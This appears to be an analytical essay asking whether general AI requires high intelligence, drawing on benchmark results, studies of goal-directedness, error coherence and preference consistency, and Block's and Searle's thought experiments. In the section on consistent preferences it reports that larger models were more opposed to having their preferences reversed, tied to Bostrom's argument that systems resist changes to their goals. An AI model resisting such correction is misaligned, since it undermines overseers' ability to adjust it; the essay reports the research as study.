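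The other reason is that most of the correlations became negative once he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. This too is largely automatic, because the factor was almost an equal average of the five tests, and the differences between five scores and their own average must add up to zero. If one score is above the average, the others combined must be below it by the same amount, so the expected average correlation is about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, with difficult mathematics still correlated with difficult science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

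None of these studies included AlphaGo or AlphaFold, which could not have taken the tests. Leaving out such systems makes a large difference to the correlations between tests. Suppose five language models take tests of Go, protein folding and essay writing. The first scores 10 on all three, the second scores 20, and so on up to 50. The correlation between any two tests is then 1. Adding three specialists, each scoring 100 on a different test and 0 on the other two, changes it to −0.30.

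The general factor is therefore a property of the particular group of systems tested. The models in these studies have similar designs, learn from much the same text and come from companies that compete on the same benchmarks. AI systems built differently could show much weaker correlations. Many models have done better than ordinary people at graduate-level science questions but worse at abstract visual puzzles, so if people were added to the sample, no single scale could rank them and the models correctly on both tests.

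### The uneven results of 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are both broad and highly capable, so they can't show whether a system could be broad without being highly capable. But a broad system can still be much better at some tasks than others, as these models are.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of exploiting security flaws. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, with an average of about 40 minutes per task.

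Results in AI research are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do the company's own research work. In October they completed about 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that results varied greatly by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

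These percentages can't be compared directly, because the gap between 98% on one test and 46% on another may reflect the choice of questions as much as the abilities tested. The failures at programming are also weak evidence about breadth. Most people couldn't do any of those tasks, and an agent that does a quarter of them can do that kind of work to some extent, so its weakness is in level or reliability. A profile is jagged in the stricter sense only if the system does poorly at something that people find no harder than the things it does well.

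Housework is a better candidate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, such as putting an object on a shelf (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A healthy adult would find most household tasks much easier than research mathematics.

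The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, because an adult has spent decades learning to control a body, while the model had five attempts at each task. A person who had to operate an unfamiliar robot by writing code might do worse. Success in 61 new scenes after so little practice could count as evidence of learning breadth. But the score alone doesn't show how much the model learned from its attempts, since it may already have known a lot about robots from its training.

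The gap in physical tasks is also closing quickly. Playground tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. The recent rise weakens the case that language models are unsuited to physical work, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

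The ranking of models changes slightly with the type of task. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. On a test with physical robot arms, Astra scored 79 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 78, while Fable scored 75, even though Fable was well ahead of Sol in the overall ranking. This pattern fits a strong general factor with some specialization.

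ARC-AGI scores are more directly relevant to learning breadth, because François Chollet designed the series to test how well a system deals with unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 scored no more than 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore small interactive games and work out the rules and goal for itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

This counts against the older complaint that language models can do many things but learn very little during use. It doesn't show that they can learn anything a person can, since small games with clear rules are easier to explore than a new job. According to the software company MindStudio, the team behind the benchmark has said that a nearly perfect score does not prove general intelligence, though it did call the result a real step change in interactive reasoning. MindStudio also points out that Astra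 used extra software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The older models in OpenAI's comparison took the test under less favourable conditions.

### What tools and memory add

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To use it as an agent, developers add a "harness", software that gives it instructions, runs its code, connects it to tools and manages its memory. If a better harness lets the model do more kinds of task, breadth can increase without any change in the model.

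Memory is one example. OpenAI found that changing two settings improved the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One setting let the model keep its previous reasoning, and the other let it compress old material to make room for new. A player who forgot every conclusion after each move would struggle to work out the rules of a game, however clever each move was. Artificial Analysis's robot test also depends on memory, since a model has to record anything it learns from practice in its notes and code.

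In robotics, whether a language model succeeds at all can depend on how it is connected to the machine. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves. But they could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they supervised a controller that other developers had already trained to move the robot, because the controller supplied the skill the models lacked.

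*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives figures for GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of control software. The model operated a two-armed robot in a fixed experimental setup.

| Method of control | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra directs movements from what it sees | Harder | 90% |
| Conventional robot software | Harder | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra picks ready-made movements from written descriptions | Simpler | 25% |
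| Jev, another system, picks ready-made movements in the same way | Simpler | 0% |

The comparison is imperfect because Astra took a different test with each method. But it did much better on the harder test, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain the difference. Unless the simpler test was awkward in some other way, the change in software accounts for most of the gap between 25% and 90%. Software doesn't explain every difference in the table, though, because Jev failed every time with the method that sometimes worked for Astra.

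Toropov's and Anthropic's results seem to conflict, since ready-made movements helped in only one of them. The robots and models were different. A trained controller can also adjust a movement as it happens, while a fixed movement chosen from a written list can't adapt if an object is slightly out of place. Anthropic also noticed that newer models were better at changing their approach when something went wrong. A good harness can make up for a missing skill, but a model still needs some ability to choose between tools and detect when one has failed.

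Whether this separates breadth from intelligence depends on whether the intelligence belongs to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how the parts work and people will use them together. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model will seem more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

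If intelligence belongs to the whole system, a tool can increase breadth and intelligence together. If it belongs to the model, a developer can make the system broader by adding a calculator, a map and a trained controller without making the model more intelligent. A model of modest intelligence could then run a fairly broad system, provided that other people or programs had already solved the hard parts of each task. It would have difficulty with any new kind of task for which nobody had made a tool.

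## Do goal pursuit and consistency grow with intelligence?

People often expect an AGI to have sustained goal pursuit, consistent preferences, and autonomy, the ability to work without human supervision. These traits concern how a system behaves, not the range of things it can do. A system with good tools could do many kinds of task and still abandon most of them halfway through. If all three traits depend on intelligence, a general system of low intelligence would be erratic and need constant supervision.

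### Any goal at any level

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligent system could aim only to count the grains of sand on an island, and its intelligence would not lead it to adopt a more worthwhile goal.

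The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a system can have. Whether AGI requires high intelligence depends instead on how well a system of low intelligence can pursue any goal. Two systems of different intelligence might both aim to count sand, but the less intelligent one may lose count or fail to find a beach. The thesis could be true even if only intelligent systems could pursue a goal for long.

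Bostrom defines intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so planning is part of intelligence by definition. He also allows for exceptions at low levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations. It may also be that a system has a motivation only if that motivation is integrated with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. These exceptions hardly affect his argument about superintelligence, but they matter for a weak AGI.

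He also gives a reason to expect more intelligent systems to keep their goals. A system is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from being changed. A more intelligent system is more likely to recognise this. But a simple system would also keep its goal if its designers had made the goal permanent, so a steady goal doesn't require intelligence.

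### Ability and the use of ability

When a system fails to reach a goal, it may have lacked the ability or failed to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

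goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a simulated world. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so the model should measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues also test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task. From this they calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

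A system with little ability can be fully goal-directed by this measure. Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. One model measures blocks well enough to build towers of 16.8 centimetres but builds towers of only 16.2. It gains 1.2 centimetres over the random average out of a possible 1.8, so its score is about 0.67. Another model measures so badly that it could build towers of at most 16 centimetres, and it does, so it scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

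In the other tasks, the models had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions they also had to build the towers, with one action in five going wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupting them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even on these small problems. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

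The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all the tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of a model. It was only weakly related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

This is reasonable evidence that the tendency to use an ability can vary separately from the ability. But the study tested only eight models, all on tasks involving blocks, and the two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also among the newest. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the simulated world's replies. Some models may also have stopped measuring early because their developers had trained them to keep their answers short.

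The score is also designed to leave out ability, but sustained goal pursuit in the ordinary sense depends on it. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. A system that can correct its mistakes will do better, but noticing a mistake also takes ability. So pursuing a long and difficult goal seems to depend on level of ability, even if the tendency to keep trying does not.

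Results alone also can't establish which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong goal may still behave well, because good behaviour helps it achieve that goal.

### Random and systematic errors

In an essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". Many people who worry about AI assume the opposite, that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more single-mindedly.

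To test this, he asked scientists he knew to list 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Within each group (living creatures, organizations and AI models), those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

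Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He suggests that a clever animal's behaviour might look incoherent only because people can't follow its plans. The ranking may also reflect how many goals an agent has rather than how badly it pursues them. One or two goals explain nearly everything a sea anemone does, while a person has a job, friends and hobbies. Even if intelligent agents are less coherent, they may achieve more. An agent that applies 90% of an ability of 10 to its goal has an effective ability of 9, while one that applies 50% of an ability of 100 has an effective ability of 50.

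Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with measurements of AI models' errors. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error and variance is the random part. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its total error is the same. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. They used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and usually gave a model each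 task at least 30 times.

The random share rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones still had a larger random share, although both were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were less random. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error. They apparently learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it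 consistently.

A larger random share of error doesn't mean that a model behaves more randomly. If a small model has 60 units of systematic error and 40 of random error, and a large one has 10 and 20, the random share rises from 40% to 67% even though the random error has halved. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, similarly argues that by the study's measure a model that was almost never wrong could count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

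The objection is sound, so the measure can't show that intelligent systems pursue goals less consistently. The study does show that random failures matter relatively more on long tasks and that making a model larger may not solve this. Averaging eight answers helps by cutting the variance to an eighth, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Consistent preferences

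Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models have more consistent preferences. They showed 23 language models pairs of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. There were 500 outcomes in all. They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much the value fluctuates:

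P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x has an average value of 1 and y has an average value of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If a model's preferences are consistent, these values should predict choices that the researchers did not use to calculate them. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the values predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Across the models, the accuracy of these predictions correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so MMLU scores account for about 57% of the variation in this measure of consistency.

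The largest models' preferences were also circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option they valued most more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about keeping goals.

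These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because as a model improves, its choices can become more consistent overall while a growing share of its remaining errors is random.

However, the correlation may partly reflect how well the models understand the options. A weak model that misreads them will choose inconsistently whatever its preferences are. The models in the main experiment also only stated their preferences, and their choices had no consequences.

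### Tests of preferences in 2026

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) dealt with the second problem by making 20 models start on the tasks they chose. The models chose, for example, which of two questions to answer or whether to do a short or long version of a task. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than long versions of creative ones. This confirms the main result of Mazeika and colleagues with different tasks and newer models, though it doesn't rule out that weaker models understand the choices less well.

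A stricter test produced a different result. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model that prefers a treatment that relieves a disease to a new library should also prefer a cure for the disease to the library.

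Models passed only 59.5% of these comparisons on average, although they nearly always picked the better version when they saw two versions side by side. The results for one family of models show the effects of size and of reasoning before answering:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
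| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, had a pass rate of 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency does not come from greater capability and that reasoning matters more than size. But reasoning usually lets a model solve harder problems, so its benefit is some evidence that consistency does depend on capability. GLM-4.5, however, became less consistent with reasoning on.

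The test is also very strict, because each comparison has six steps from worse to better and one small dip means failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps were in order. However, the test can be too lenient, because a model that ignores the differences between versions never dips and so always passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed very little from one version to the next.

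One kind of test probably measures consistency about large differences in value, and the other measures consistency about small ones. More capable models seem to be more consistent about large differences, but there is no good evidence yet that they are more consistent about small ones.

Consistent preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models chose consistently; fitted values predicted 94.4% of their choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

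Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote them could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. They also took some account of the sponsor, since their work got worse when the money would go to something harmful. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest, so consistent choices are weak evidence of sustained goal pursuit.

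Preferences can also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the deployment context. If this is common, a model could be consistent within each job but not across jobs, which would be a serious weakness in a general system.

### Autonomy

Aguirre treats autonomy as separate from intelligence. It is harder to relate to a system's level of intelligence because it depends partly on what people allow the system to do. A lift runs all day without supervision, while a language model that can manage a project may do nothing until someone instructs it.

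Everitt and colleagues expect more goal-directed models to make more autonomous agents, but they did not test this. None of these studies measured how long systems of different levels could work unsupervised on the same varied set of tasks, so they don't show how closely autonomy depends on level. A lift works without intelligence because its engineers anticipated nearly everything that could happen to it. A general system would meet situations nobody had anticipated, and would have to notice its own mistakes and decide when to ask for help. If it did this badly, people could safely leave it alone only with tasks where mistakes did little harm or were easy to reverse.

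## Could a system with no intelligence behave as if it had general intelligence?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine whose programmers have prepared a reply to everything anyone could say. He concludes that the machine could talk as sensibly as a person while having no intelligence at all. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, which people of very modest ability also have.

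### A machine with every reply prepared

Block argues against the view that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. A single pass proves little, because people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and asking about them. Joseph Weizenbaum created the program, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

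Block therefore considers a more careful version of the view, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that no judge happens to make. His argument against it has six steps:

1. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
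3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the behavioural view counts it as intelligent.
5. But all it does is search a list. In Block's words, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.
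6. The behavioural view is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block's reasoning allows that a machine could be intelligent even though people programmed it. He says programmers could give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and its solutions would then be its own. When the list-searching machine makes a pun, by contrast, somebody on the team wrote that pun for that exact conversation. He adds that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers. It lacks a certain richness of processing, though Block admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is.

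The argument also covers behaviour other than talk. If a robot's sensors can register only a finite number of signals, programmers could in principle store an action for every possible history of signals over a fixed period. The robot would then display all the AGI traits. It would even seem to learn, because if someone taught it a card game, its stored actions afterwards would be those of a person who had learned the game. It would have no intelligence by Xu's definition, since nothing in it ever adapts.

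### The size of the table

Block roughly estimates how many conversations the machine would have to store. He supposes that an hour's test contains 100 sentences and that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences to choose from each time, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine would need fewer, because it has to store only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the number falls to 10⁷⁵⁰.

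Much shorter conversations still require enormous tables. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) counts 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Many of these are gibberish. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each word is about as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely ones. This gives a more cautious estimate of 32¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10⁷⁰ conversations.

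Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural view is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is physically impossible. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the whole list could fit inside a head. This conflicts with current physics, which limits how much information any region of space can hold, however finely matter divides.

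### Adding by table and by procedure

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaces conversation with addition, a task people understand completely. Someone who can't add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to write down each total.

One possible book has a chapter for every ten-digit number, each chapter has a section for every ten-digit number, and so on for twenty levels, with the correct total printed at the end of each path. A person using this book would only be looking up answers. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. Printing just some of them wouldn't help, because a book with 10²⁰ entries, roughly the most anyone could store when Levesque was writing, would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer for a randomly chosen list.

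Another book, the size of a pamphlet, has a table of the sums of single digits and rules for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorized this book would have learned to add, even if they didn't realize that the symbols stood for numbers.

Levesque also considers a table that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. A person can use it to add two of these numbers without knowing how to add. To add twenty numbers, the person has to use the table repeatedly and keep track of what to carry, which Levesque counts as real addition with unusually large "digits". So the table can replace the skill of adding in the narrow task, but it is only part of the procedure in the broader one. This is a good reason to take breadth seriously as evidence of intelligence, because as a task broadens, the number of possible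 cases soon exceeds what any memory can hold.

Levesque infers that nobody could fake an unrestricted conversation, since it is far more complicated than a sum. His argument is convincing for lookup tables but less so for other shortcuts, because a speaker who is stuck can make a joke or change the subject, whereas a sum has only one right answer.

### What a minute of conversation can prove

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a lookup table. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random questions. A guesser might get through a few rounds by luck, but the chance that the questioner is wrongly convinced shrinks rapidly with more rounds.

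Suppose a system can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge tries k of them at random. The probability that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of the trials is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A long run of successes is therefore very strong evidence of a general capacity that extends to conversations the judge never tried.

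Shieber then assumes, very generously, that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A list of replies covering conversations of about 670 bits would exceed this limit, because 2⁶⁷⁰ is more than 10²⁰⁰. At five bits per word, that is roughly 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation would need about 800 words, or four minutes, to exceed the limit. Any real system that can handle most conversations of this length must use something more compact than a list of replies.

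The calculation assumes that judges choose at random from everything they could say, but real judges tend to begin with a greeting and ask about familiar subjects. A modest table could therefore last longer than calculated. Block proposes a hybrid that combines a relatively small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Shieber's argument doesn't rule out such a hybrid. But a judge who asked strange questions would soon go beyond its stored replies, and its success would then depend on how wide a range of questions the tricks could handle.

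Shieber also explains that a published transcript is weaker evidence than a conversation of one's own, because only the judge knows that the questions were not arranged in advance. A judge can still be fooled if the system has outside help. For example, a six-line program could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

### What remains of Block's argument

Shieber agrees with Block that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, because a being in some other possible universe could produce it with a lookup table. Nobody can build that table in this universe, so Block's machine gives no reason to expect the first AGI to work that way. People can therefore still infer intelligence from good conversation, even though "intelligence" can't simply mean the ability to produce it.

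A compact system isn't necessarily intelligent. Shieber assumes the step from compactness to intelligence and says that some other argument might defeat it. Choi's measure of intelligence divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. The result falls toward zero as a table grows, but for a short multiplication program it rises without limit, because the same few rules give correct answers for longer and longer numbers. Choi and Xu agree about tables but disagree about a compact procedure that never learns. Choi says that the program "knows" multiplication, whereas Xu denies that a calculator has any intelligence.

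Block also gave an example that needs no giant table. A robot's computer contains a complete description of your psychology, and the robot says whatever the computer calculates you would say. Block thought this robot was arguably not thinking, since it only calculated the results of your thoughts. That claim is much harder to accept than his verdict on the table, because a calculation that follows every step of a person's reasoning involves rich processing. Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

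Whether the table would count as AGI depends on what AGI has to reproduce. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish projects that try to match human behaviour by any means from those that also try to match the mechanisms behind it. If matching behaviour is enough, the table would be an AGI, even though it has no intelligence and is impossible to build. A definition that also requires matching the mechanisms could exclude it.

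### The Chinese room

People often discuss Block's machine together with a thought experiment from about the same time, in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the characters to produce answers that seem to come from a native speaker. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer doesn't either, because it has nothing the man lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he later restated his conclusion as the claim that running a program is not enough for consciousness or for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things.

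Searle argues that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for understanding. Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and his argument rules out only crude methods such as searching a list. He explicitly rejects the broader conclusion and holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Block's machine could not be built, because the universe is too small to hold its list. This objection isn't enough to answer Searle, because his rulebook could be a compact program.

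The best-known answer to Searle is that the whole system of man and book understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque uses the two addition books to argue against this reply. He says that a book small enough to exist would have to contain real procedures, so anyone who memorized it would have acquired the skill. This argument works well for addition, where the skill is just following the right procedure. It is weaker for Chinese, because a man could follow rules for the character for "dog" perfectly without knowing that it refers to dogs.

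Choi argues that a system needs nothing beyond correct outputs wherever people can specify which outputs are correct. A supporter of Searle would answer that Searle's Chinese room is already assumed to give correct outputs, and that the dispute is over whether it lacks anything else.

Searle grants that the Chinese room converses perfectly, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine could do, which is all that matters for AGI defined by behaviour. If he is right and intelligence requires understanding, a computer could have every AGI trait and no intelligence. The answer to this section's question would then be yes, but only because of what "intelligence" means, and the system would be no easier to build.

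### How a system passed a test

Even if a system can't be a giant table, it may pass a particular test in a way that doesn't generalize. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls it a logical fallacy to infer a system's method from its success. A general method would pass the test, but so might a method that works only for that test.

One of his examples is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the board. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Someone with more insight would notice that each domino covers one black and one red square, but removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer for this board, but only the second gives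 an immediate answer for much larger ones.

Roitblat is right that a single correct answer doesn't reveal the method, but several tests together can. If the examiner kept increasing the size of the board, the program that tried every arrangement would soon take impossibly long. Like most scientific conclusions, a conclusion about method can be well supported without being logically certain.

He also warns against giving machines tests designed for people. A large vocabulary is evidence of a child's intelligence because, among children, it tends to go with other abilities. Developers determine a model's vocabulary, so the same score doesn't mean the same thing for a model. The *Nature* commentary complains that people accept weaker evidence of intelligence from each other than from machines. His point partly answers this, because people already know that other people have human brains.

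Roitblat also claims that current models can report known insights but can't solve a problem of this kind unless someone has published the answer. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so that claim is out of date.

### Are language models look-up tables?

Critics of language models often say that the models have memorized their answers, which is plausible for many psychological tests. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that the exact wording of questions from experiments on people is often on the web, so it is probably in the training data. A model that gives human-like answers to those questions may be repeating text it was trained on.

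A broader version of the charge is that language models work like look-up tables in general. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) finds this view, or something close to it, in several papers. According to one of them, from 2020, a model would need to memorize infinitely many prompt-response pairs to cope with unfamiliar conversations.

Shieber's calculation rules out a pure lookup table for any model that can hold an unrestricted conversation. A table for even 100 words of English would need around 10¹⁵⁰ entries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models can pass the Turing test, and they have only billions or trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The remaining possibility is something like Block's hybrid, with a very large store of memorized patterns and ways of stretching them to fit new cases.

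Yetman describes two experiments that test whether a model does more than retrieve what it has memorized. In the first, researchers trained a small model on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games and tested it on games of every kind, including those left out. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, although it could not have memorized many of the positions.

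In the second experiment, researchers gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were shuffled. The researchers also changed all the codes while keeping the distances and directions between colours the same. The model had almost certainly never seen these new pairs, but it still scored 36%. It seems to have used the way the colours relate to each other, not just its memory of individual codes.

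Both experiments are good evidence that the models were not using a table of exact answers. They are weaker evidence of general ability, since one model was trained only on Othello and the other got most of the colours wrong. They also date from 2022 and 2023, long before today's models.

A defender of the memorization view could say that models retrieve approximate matches. A translation system that had learned the French for "kitten" might handle the unfamiliar word "kitty" by matching the pairs of letters the two words share. Yetman replies that a system that sorts new words by shared features already represents those features internally, so approximate retrieval uses representations rather than replacing them. The reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion more modest, because even Chollet's imagined program, which owes its skill to stored responses, would count as having representations.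 Yetman doesn't claim that representations amount to thought or understanding.

### Competence and mistakes

Mistakes have the same ambiguity as successes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, the internal abilities a task calls on, and performance, the behavior an observer sees. A person who knows the rules of grammar may still garble a sentence when tired or distracted. A language model may likewise fail because a question makes an irrelevant extra demand or because the model runs out of computation. A failure counts against a general ability only if lacking that ability explains the failure better than any explanation that leaves the ability intact.

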